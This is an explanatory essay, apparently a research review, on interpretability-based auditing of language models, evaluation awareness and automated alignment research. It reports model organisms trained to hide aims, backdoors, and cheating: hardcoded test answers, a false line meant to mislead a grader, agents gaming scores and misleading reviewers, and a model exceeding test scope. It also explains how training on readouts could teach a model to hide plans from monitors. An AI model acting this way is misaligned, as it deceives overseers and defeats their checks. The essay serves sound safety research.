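Agents have a clear advantage over people because they can repeat the same audit many times without remembering the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used this to compare auditing tools, running 16 audits on each of 56 models with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 audits. Agents are also cheap. CHIVE, the system that Karvonen and colleagues built to explain odd behaviour by editing prompts, costs about $1 to $2 per investigation, and one batch of 28,330 investigations cost about $26,000.

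These searches still need people. Early versions of CHIVE flagged mostly uninteresting behaviours, and fixing this by reviewing examples by hand took more manual effort than any other part of the system. Another of Anthropic's 2025 agents found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models, but a person has to read the many suspicious transcripts it produces. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent picked out all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. This test was fairly easy because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

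### An audit without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused Anthropic's auditing game to test whether NLAs help. The game's model is a model organism, meaning researchers deliberately gave it a flaw to test methods for finding flaws. Its hidden aim is to please reward models, the systems that score a language model's replies during training.

The researchers trained this aim into Claude Haiku 3.5 in two stages. They first trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as favoring recipes with chocolate and disfavoring advice to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

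The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which didn't know about the original game. It had to find out why the model behaved oddly, and it won if its report established that the model knew of reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. Depending on the run, the agent could talk to the model, read NLA explanations, inspect SAE features or search the training data.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
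|---|---|---|
| None | 12–15% wins, against under 3% without an NLA | No reliable gain |
| All of it | More wins | No reliable gain |
| Only the pretraining data, which included the Oxford documents | No gain, since search alone did well | No reliable gain |

In a typical success without training data, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate and read NLA explanations that described this as an example of known reward-model bias. The SAE had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. An SAE can only learn features for concepts that appear often enough in its training data, and this one was trained on generic text. In the 2025 experiments, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the Oxford documents and failed with one that was not trained on them.

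The NLA had also trained on generic text, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had initialised it from the flawed model, whose weights already contained the Oxford study. This advantage was fair, because an auditor of a real model could do the same. But the verbalizer may have drawn the idea of reward-model bias from its own weights instead of from the activation. In that case, the agent would still learn the hidden aim, but it would be wrong about what the model was representing at that moment. Giving the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help distinguish the two explanations.

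Knowing the answer also helped the researchers. They trained the NLA on a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at the team's usual depth, two-thirds of the way through the model, produced text that named individual biases but never mentioned reward models. An auditor who didn't know the aim might have to train several NLAs to find a useful layer. Even with a good layer, the agent failed at least 85% of the time without training data, and the NLA did not significantly increase the number of individual biases the agent found.

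Searching the pretraining data worked so well because the data contained the explanation in plain words. Agents often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately, so the NLA was almost a distraction. Agents did worse when they could also search the later training data, because they assumed the problem had started there and spent most of their time searching it.

Anthropic points out that in a real model the harmful data might be extremely rare, or the problem might not come from any specific data. Search would then be much less useful. But an NLA might also struggle, because the model in this game had read a description of its own flaw.

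### Searching activations directly

The SAE results raise the possibility that trained interpretability tools are partly elaborate ways of searching their own training data. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, tested whether ordinary search could replace them. They ran about 3,900 documents through Gemma-2-9B and stored 26 million activations, each with the text around it. Their agent, HARP, receives a new activation without its text and repeats three steps:

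1. It retrieves the stored activations most similar to the new one and reads the texts they came from.
2. It guesses what the texts have in common and averages the matching activations into a direction u of length 1.
3. It removes that direction from the activation a, leaving a − (u · a) u, and searches again with what remains.

For instance, HARP might first find that an activation concerns music. After it removes that direction, the next search can find something less prominent, such as chart positions.

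HARP's lists of concepts covered the content of congressional bills and Wikipedia passages better than lists from an SAE or an activation oracle. HARP was also better at extracting secrets from fine-tuned models, even though it ran on a small model, GPT-4o-mini. At first it did badly on the bills because its database contained hardly any legal text. Adding a small set of legal documents fixed this, whereas an SAE or an oracle would have needed retraining.

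Retrieval is suited to finding a passage's topics, since passages with similar activations tend to share topics. It would be less useful for a thought that resembles nothing in the database. Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude that existing trained tools don't yet reveal much beyond their training data, and they call for benchmarks that require tools to do so. The NLA audit comes closer to such a benchmark than the topic tests do, because the NLA's own training text did not include the Oxford documents. But the verbalizer's starting weights already contained the information in those documents.

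### Whether internal tools help an auditing agent

Sheshadri and colleagues tested a wider range of flaws. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, and trained it not to confess. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses at its behaviour. When the agent could only chat with the model, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of audits.

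The best additional tool used only the target's text output, not its internals. Another language model wrote a variety of text openings, the target continued them outside the usual chat format, and the agent read the results. The agent succeeded 58.0% of the time with this tool. When it had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with chat alone, and in two-thirds of those audits it never tried to write any.

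The five internal tools helped only on the easiest models, where they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. These models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with stricter training against confessing, the tools lowered the success rate by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points. Steering models towards honesty was particularly harmful, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

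The internal tools made a large difference in one case, where the target was sceptical about AI regulation. The agent noticed this in only 1 of 16 audits by chatting with the target, but in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle. Two of the prompting tools did slightly better, at 15 of 16.

An agent can also fail to use good evidence. One model faked solutions to programming problems by hardcoding the answers to test cases. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. The agent was Haiku 4.5, a small model, so the gap may shrink with stronger agents.

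Internal tools also gave no clear gain when Karvonen and colleagues asked stronger agents to predict how an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The team also varied how often Claude Opus 4.8 could use each tool and how much output it received, and scored its predictions by the probability that it rated a true claim above a false one. In all these settings, the tools changed the score by between −0.012 and +0.004, and no change was distinguishable from zero.

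Karvonen and colleagues explain why the same kinds of tools do better in auditing games. An implanted flaw often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, so an auditor can look at the token where the model's reply begins and flag any concept that appears nowhere in the text. The successful NLA audits fit this pattern, since the explanations mentioned reward models, which are unrelated to a conversation about a recipe, most often at that token. When ordinary behaviour goes wrong, the cause is usually something in the prompt, such as a misleading variable name, so a tool that identifies it adds nothing to what the agent can already read.

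It isn't clear which case is closer to real misalignment. A model with a single hidden aim might represent it in unrelated conversations, as the model organism does. But if misalignment arises only from particular details of a situation, there may be no out-of-place concept to find.

In the same study, Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether models have an advantage in predicting their own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how edits would change their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. In Li and colleagues' experiments on hints, however, each model was better at predicting itself. Karvonen and colleagues' edits were far more varied than removing a hint, so the advantage may be limited to narrow tasks.

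### Findings nobody thought to look for

The best-known unexpected finding from NLAs is the malformed training data that made Claude Opus 4.6 answer English prompts in Russian, though someone might have thought of this cause without an NLA.

Karvonen and colleagues checked this for four of the NLA case studies. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, and asked each ten times for five possible explanations. The models' training data ended before the NLA paper appeared. The table shows how often the right explanation was among the first three.

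| Behaviour | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering English prompts in another language | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Misreporting a tool's result | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Planning a rhyme in advance | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Repeating an answer its own reasoning contradicts | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In the last case, Opus 4.6 kept answering 48 although its working gave 24. The NLA's output suggested that Opus 4.6 had memorised the problem with the wrong answer, and the output of both older models suggested the same.

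This weakens the claim that NLAs produce hypotheses nobody would have had. NLAs can still be useful, because a list of guesses doesn't identify the right one, and the explanations gave the researchers a reason to look for one kind of faulty data. The test may also have been slightly too easy. The researchers knew the causes when they described the behaviours, and the rhyming result had appeared in earlier research on Haiku 3.5. Still, if Karvonen and colleagues are right that people will rarely find a behaviour that a leading model can't explain approximately within 10 to 100 guesses, choosing between explanations matters more than producing them.

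Agents can already find odd behaviours that people weren't looking for. CHIVE searches tens of thousands of prompts without a fixed list of behaviours. It found that a model had turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". The story stayed a comedy when the phrase was changed to "I love being accepted". CHIVE found this by sampling replies and editing prompts, without access to activations.

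### Suspicion of a test that the model doesn't state

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. They can easily detect it when the model writes that it suspects a test, and NLAs might also detect it when the model doesn't mention its suspicion.

In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that the engineer is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and gave no sign of suspicion, but an NLA explanation described the situation as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

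Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured models' awareness of being tested in 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. They took 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript and had another model read the NLA explanations for those tokens. They counted a transcript as aware if any of the 50 explanations referred to a test. On 10 of the 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and on seven of those 10 the model never stated any suspicion. Anthropic reports 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% for ordinary use of Claude.

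Nobody can observe a model's belief directly, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved as expected in three situations:

- They compared evaluations with real use. The measure was low for real use, and the two Claude Code sessions it flagged out of 50 were both about designing evaluations.
- They steered the model with a vector made from prompts that said it was or wasn't being tested. On six evaluations, steering towards awareness raised the measure and steering away lowered it.
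- They had Claude rewrite prompts from 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within noise.

The checks are good evidence that the measure is related to awareness, but each has a weakness. Someone who read only the transcripts might also tell tests from real use, and would probably find the rewritten prompts less test-like, so a verbalizer could be picking up the same cues from the text. Steering is harder to explain this way, but it adds a "being tested" direction to the activations, and an NLA might report that direction whether or not it works like a belief. Some explanations counted as showing awareness only name a benchmark or its format, and recognising a familiar type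 of chemistry question is different from suspecting that a safety test is a trap.

The percentages depend on how many tokens are sampled, so they are only meaningful in comparison with one another. Suppose each explanation has a 0.5% chance of mentioning a test. With 50 tokens, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰ = 22%, and with 200 tokens it is 63%. The 26% for SWE-bench Verified therefore suggests more awareness than the figure of under 1% does, if the researchers sampled both in the same way, but it doesn't mean that the model thinks it is being tested 26% of the time. The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test it was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model openly stated its suspicion, apparently because the 50 random tokens often missed the short passage where it did so. Even explanations of tokens right beside such passages didn't mention a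 test.

Researchers could also ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the model might work out the answer only when asked, and that a deceptive model might lie. They argue that an NLA has less opportunity to combine clues because it processes one activation at a time, and that its training rewards it for describing the activation fully. They don't base these arguments on a direct comparison of the two methods.

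A probe would avoid both problems, as they acknowledge, and could run on every token with little compute. Researchers have to know what they want a probe to detect, but they already look for evaluation awareness, and the prompt pairs used to build the steering vector could help train a probe for it. An NLA is more useful when the auditor doesn't know in advance which thought matters, or wants to know what made the model suspicious.

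### Concepts without a human word

Activation oracles, NLAs and automated labels all describe a model's internals in existing words. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that existing words can't be enough because people and machines divide the world into different concepts. Some machine concepts have no human equivalent, and others only resemble one. They propose inventing new words for these concepts.

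Using a new word for a feature helps avoid confusing it with a similar human concept. OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a review was positive and named it the "sentiment neuron", which suggests that it tracks what people mean by sentiment. A new name would remind researchers that the two may differ. Unlike a paragraph describing the feature, a short word can also be combined with other words, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

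Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in ordinary words may be able to express any concept, but they think communication would suffer, as it would if people had to define a house every time they mentioned one. They also expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen once machines outperform people, because people by definition don't yet know how to do what such machines do. Others expect the gap to close as models learn more from people.

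Researchers can teach a model a new word without changing its weights by adding a token and training only its embedding until the token produces the behaviour they want. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), one such word made Gemma-3-4B-IT answer in a single sentence. When asked for synonyms, Gemma suggested "lack", among other words, which few people would connect with short answers. The researchers call a word a machine-only synonym if it affects the model in the same way but doesn't make sense to people. An NLA can also develop private codes that people can't understand.

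The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play better than any human. They started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. For each one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it rejected, and looked for a direction v in its activations such that

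v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at each step, where z is the activation. Among the directions that met this condition, they preferred those with few non-zero entries.

Most of these directions were of little use, so the team filtered them for teachability and novelty. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then tested that version on new positions. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. To test for novelty, they reconstructed each remaining direction from activations on human games and, separately, from activations on AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the more accurate reconstruction, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

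Four top grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts from examples, without being given a description in words. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the grandmasters' scores rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 52. The improvement is encouraging, but the study had no control group that saw AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, so the grandmasters may have picked up its general style, or the second set may have been easier. The experiment with neural-network students did include such a control, and the students learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions. The grandmasters did not learn every concept. One of them found AlphaZero's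 move in a puzzle about gaining space while behind in material, but did not find its move in a later puzzle on the same idea.

It is also unclear how far these concepts are beyond what human language can express. After seeing one solution, a grandmaster explained in ordinary chess terms that a bishop move was clever because it provoked a pawn move that weakened Black's position. Schut and colleagues observe that the concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that break the usual principles of play. People may be able to describe such a combination even if they have no word for it.

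The study's test of whether a concept can be taught is the part that is useful for interpretability. Researchers could apply the same test to an SAE feature that nobody can label. If people who study the texts that activate it most strongly get better at predicting where it will activate next, they have learned something about the feature even if they can't name it. HARP's lists of similar texts could serve as teaching material.

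### Information that may be impossible to verbalise

Learning from examples still requires a concept that people can recognise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a more basic worry, that a model may hold information it can't express in language. For example, a model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. The model may be unable to name the trigger even when other interpretability techniques can detect it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are unsure whether an NLA would find such information, though they say this hasn't been an obstacle in their audits so far. That is limited reassurance, because auditors who relied on NLAs might never notice what they missed.

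Probes and SAEs don't depend on the model's ability to describe itself, so they may be able to detect some of this information. But both look for directions, so they can miss information that a model stores in more complicated ways. An NLA might be able to read some of that information.

The reconstruction score sets only a loose limit on how much an NLA leaves out. The Claude NLAs explain 60% to 80% of the variance in activations, leaving 20% to 40% unexplained. The unexplained part may include detail that didn't fit into 500 tokens, the reconstructor's own error, and information that no description could convey, but the score doesn't measure these separately.

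## Whether a system's findings about itself can count as safety evidence

Developers could use internal readouts, meaning descriptions or scores that come from a model's activations, to help decide whether a model is safe to release. The main objection is that this is circular:

1. The explainer is the target model or a copy of it.
2. It may therefore share the target's blind spots, or even its aims.
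3. People can't check most of what it reports.
4. So its reports can't show that the target is safe.

The premises are all partly true, but the conclusion holds for some reports and fails for others.

### Testing the circularity argument

Explainers usually start as copies of the target, but a developer can choose which version to copy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically start their Claude NLAs from a snapshot taken early in the target's later training. These NLAs also seem to work on other versions of the same model, though the team didn't study this carefully. An explainer copied before a suspect stage of training can't have picked up an aim from that stage, but it can still have one that arose earlier.

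In the NLA research, other Claude models also wrote the warm-start summaries, judged which claims were false, ran the audits and graded them. If all Claude models misread something in the same way, none of these steps would catch it. Two of the researchers checked some of the grading by reading 186 explanations for signs of evaluation awareness, and they agreed with the automated grader 97% of the time. This suggests that the automated grades are close to those a person would give, but it doesn't test whether the explanations are true.

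The concern that an explainer shares its target's aims requires a stronger assumption than the concern that it shares the target's blind spots. To protect the target, the explainer would have to work out from a single activation that an accurate description would expose something, and then leave it out. NLA training discourages such omissions because it rewards accurate reconstruction, regardless of the target's preferences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suggest that an NLA may report honestly even when the target wouldn't. Their auditing game gives this some support. The NLA started as a copy of the model with the hidden aim, yet its explanations mentioned that aim, sometimes even on generic prompts.

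However, the reward only weakly discourages small omissions. If a hidden aim accounts for 0.5% of the variance in an activation, leaving it out might lower the FVE from 0.700 to 0.695, and the explainer could use the saved words to describe something else. Activation oracles aren't trained on reconstruction, so they lack even this safeguard.

People can check some of a system's findings about itself independently. In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro although the instructions prohibited it, then added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The NLA explanations described this line as a trick to mislead a grader. Anyone can confirm from the script that the line is false, but the motive is harder to confirm, and the team has no error rate for claims about motives.

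An SAE is a partly independent check because it has no aims it could share with the model. The team found strong agreement between NLA explanations and active SAE features, but the explanations were often more specific than the features, which made agreement hard to measure. Feature labels can also mislead, because people can manipulate the models that write them.

All these checks start from something the explainer reported. If it reports a problem, investigators can look for other evidence, as they did when they found the malformed training data, and the source of the lead then matters little. If it reports nothing, they have no lead to follow, yet a case that a model is safe has to rely heavily on searches that found nothing.

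The value of a clean report depends on how often the explainer would have found a problem if there had been one. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and the explainer raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless models. Bayes' rule then gives the auditor's new estimate:

| Chance of detecting a real hidden aim | Estimate after a clean report | Estimate after an alarm |
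|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.0% | 10% |
| 15% | 9.0% | 25% |
| 60% | 4.5% | 57% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 68% |

The 15% row is close to the NLA agents' success rate in the auditing game without training data. At that rate, a clean report barely changes the estimate, while an alarm more than doubles it. The circularity argument is therefore right that clean reports are still weak evidence, but wrong about alarms. It is also wrong about the cause, because a 15% detection rate would be just as much of a problem with an explainer that had nothing in common with the target.

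Researchers can measure the detection rate on model organisms. If they build the explainer from the flawed model itself, as in the auditing game, the measured rate includes any effect of the two models sharing aims. The detection rate may still be lower on real models, whose flaws could be subtler than implanted ones.

### Independence against accuracy

An explainer from another model family shares less with the target, but it may read the activations less well. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* tested such explainers with LatentQA and Patchscopes. For Patchscopes, the researchers first fitted a map from one family's activations to the other's. LatentQA mostly failed across families, and Patchscopes gave inconsistent results. The researchers also noted that a second explainer is hard to use as a check, because different explainers will describe the same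 activation differently and it is unclear how to tell which description, if any, is correct.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* has since had better results. It uses a small translator, called an adapter, for each target model and layer, so researchers can add a target by training a new adapter without changing the shared explainer. The method was competitive with strong self-explanation methods at classifying texts, retrieving facts and summarising the gist. The adapter supplied most of the information about the activation, while fine-tuning the explainer mainly taught it how to do the tasks.

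However, all three tasks are about what a text contains, so they don't show whether an outside explainer can detect an aim or suspicion that the text never mentions. Small losses in translation could matter more in such cases, because the relevant signal may be a tiny part of the activation.

Which explainer is better depends on how likely a copy is to share the target's flaw. Suppose a copy detects 60% of hidden aims when it doesn't share them and none when it does, while an outsider always detects 40%. If the chance of sharing is s, the copy detects

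0.6 × (1 − s)

of them, so it is the better choice only when s is below one third. At s = 0.3, the copy detects 42%. Using both would detect about 65% if their misses were independent, though it would also produce more false alarms.

A more independent explainer can miss things because it has less relevant information. In the auditing game, a copy saved before the model was trained on the Oxford documents would have had to infer reward-model bias from the activation alone. Its report would have been cleaner evidence about the activation, but it might have found nothing. It therefore makes sense to use a close copy to find leads and a more independent method, such as a probe or a search of the training data, to test them.

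### Training a model to produce harmless readouts

Even an accurate and independent explainer loses its value as evidence if developers train the target to produce harmless-looking readouts. Suppose they train the target on

reward = task score − λ × (probability that the readout mentions deception)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The target can avoid the penalty by no longer planning to deceive. It can also avoid it by representing the same plan in a form that the explainer doesn't pick up. The formula rewards both changes equally, and the readouts look clean either way. If training lowers the detection rate from 60% to 5%, a clean report no longer changes the auditor's estimate at all.

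The same problem arises with a model's written chain of thought. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 mentions a practice of not training on it. A model may be less able to deliberately control its activations than its words, but this does not protect against the problem, because training changes the weights that produce the activations.

Selecting models by their readouts has a similar but milder effect to training on the readouts. If a team trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the cleanest readouts, it favours versions with fewer problems but also versions whose problems the explainer misses. It is safer to use a readout to find the cause of a problem and then confirm that cause by other means. A developer who wants to train on readouts could keep one method out of training and use it only for testing, but this works only if that method doesn't depend on the same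 directions in the activations as the method used in training.

### What happened when Claude did alignment research

Self-interpretation is part of a broader plan in which AI systems do much of the research that is supposed to make their successors safe. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, tested this on a problem with a clear score. A weak model trains a stronger one, much as people might one day have to supervise systems smarter than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

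gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the best performance the strong model could reach. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half of the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and recovered 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

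The results were weaker outside the setting the agents had worked in. On new tasks, Claude's best method recovered 0.94 in maths and 0.47 in coding. The second-best recovered 0.75 in maths but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* puts the gain at 0.5 points. Anthropic notes that it tried only one idea with a simple scoring method, but also that the agents tend to exploit opportunities specific to the models and data they are given.

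The agents also tried to game the scoring. On maths, one ignored the teacher and told the student to choose the most common answer. On a task to judge whether code was correct, another ran the code. According to The Decoder, one agent worked out the test labels by trying different answers and watching how the server responded. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a larger experiment with Claude Opus 4.8. Groups of five agents worked on ten problems in small open models, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each problem, a method's overall score was the geometric mean of how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed on each of three to five benchmarks. The geometric mean makes it harder to succeed by exploiting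 a single test, because a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%.

The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. They also helped on benchmarks the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the result didn't generalise.

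After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents could pick the best of about 150 attempts. The paper has also appeared under a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which fits the evidence better.

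A monitor read the agents' records, including their reasoning, and flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating. Some attempts fell into more than one category:

- In 26, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.
- In 10, it built training data that imitated a benchmark.
- In 8, it tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its method.

Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

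The true rate of cheating could be higher than 2.4%, because that figure includes only what the monitor caught. The monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared the agents' blind spots. In its summary, Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention plans to cheat in its reasoning, but warns that this may not hold for future models. The team could measure the monitor's detection rate by adding known examples of cheating to the records and counting how many it finds.

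Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap on an automated audit of behaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The 65% figure may be a little high, because the search used the same audit to pick the best solution. The team also rejected solutions that increased evaluation awareness. This precaution is reasonable, but it favours both models that are less aware of being evaluated and models whose awareness the measure misses.

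### Research that people can't easily judge

Unlike both experiments, much of safety research has no score to aim for. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026), argues that automated research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone.

Tasks can be crisp, with clear criteria for success, or fuzzy, without them. People judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous tasks are those that people systematically misjudge. In interpretability, measuring whether a probe separates two sets of texts is crisp. Deciding whether an NLA explanation shows an intention to deceive is fuzzy, and people may judge it badly because a fluent explanation can persuade them even when it is false.

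Bowkis and colleagues accept that human researchers make such errors too, but expect AI errors to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI systems also make unfamiliar mistakes. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of a test to the model taking it. AI systems produce more work than people can review carefully, and they may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow.

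AI agents that share weights and training data may make the same mistakes. In Anthropic's April experiment, agents with the same starting point quickly settled on similar ideas. In August, 98% of the proposed methods for reducing sycophancy used the same published technique. Adding more of these agents therefore adds less evidence than adding the same number of independent researchers would.

This matters most when someone combines many findings into one estimate of risk. Suppose an auditor starts with a 20% estimate that a model is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden aim. Ten papers then each report a reassuring result, which each had a 50% chance of finding if the model is scheming and was certain to find if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the estimate falls to about 0.02%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on a false assumption that makes their results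 reassuring whether or not the model is scheming. The estimate then falls only to about 2.5%, a hundred times higher, and another ten papers with the same assumption would hardly change it.

Other sciences can recover from errors like this. Physicists once widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to drop the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research may not be able to recover in the same way, because a wrong assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

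Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. One is to train agents on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones, but checking that it has requires someone to judge the harder tasks. The other is scalable oversight, which breaks a hard question into easier parts. Some of those parts will still need difficult judgements, and existing methods have no good way to recombine uncertain answers that depend on one another. They suggest testing such methods on problems that experts can judge but non-experts can't, with non-experts as supervisors.

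They describe how automated research could fail but do not estimate how often it would. Chen and colleagues reply, in effect, that some research is safe to automate because researchers can test a fix on a benchmark instead of relying on a fallible person's judgment. That answers the worry about individual results, but someone still has to judge what the benchmark results imply about a model in real use. Interpretability is in a worse position because no benchmark can yet test whether an explanation of a model's motives is true.

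### How system cards use internal readouts

Internal readouts play a limited role in Anthropic's recent system cards, the documents it publishes about its models' abilities and risks. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, the alignment assessment covers use inside the company, training data, automated audits of behaviour and tests of honesty. The analyses of the model's internals come under the heading "Reliability of this alignment assessment" and serve mainly as a check on whether the behavioural evidence can be trusted. Anthropic has also used internals to look for problems during training, and its April card for Mythos Preview has a section on large-scale monitoring of activations in reinforcement learning transcripts.

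Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about is "very unlikely". It supports this with four narrower claims, based on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the training of the current models, and the alignment assessment. Each concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Whether together they justify "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are, which is the problem Bowkis and colleagues describe. The report also argues that safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model were misaligned, so the case doesn't depend on readouts alone.

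Both documents include a review by Claude. These reviews can be useful because people can check any mistake Claude points out. Claude's approval is much weaker evidence, for the same reason that a clean report from an explainer is.

Outside reviews help, but they have had limits. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. The reviewers expect different terms for future reviews.

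Incidents in cybersecurity tests, rather than readouts, led Anthropic to raise its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic says the incidents made it more uncertain. The UK AI Security Institute had reported one of them on August 4. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 test runs and affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access. Bowkis and colleagues fear that this kind of feedback will come too late with a more dangerous model.

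In the automated audits described in the November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or higher means that the tools' readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

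The rise is a useful warning, but the score doesn't show whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, which is one of cheema's main criticisms of the card. An outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model, cheated in 34% of runs in an environment that tempts models to cheat, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line changed Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. This is a tentative result from one environment, but the experiment measured both the direction and the size of the effect without needing access to activations.

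Anthropic could combine the two approaches. It could take the transcripts that scored 6 or higher, steer the model away from evaluation awareness just before the choice in question, and count how often the choice changes compared with steering by a random vector.

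## Whether self-analysis helps safety more than it speeds AI development

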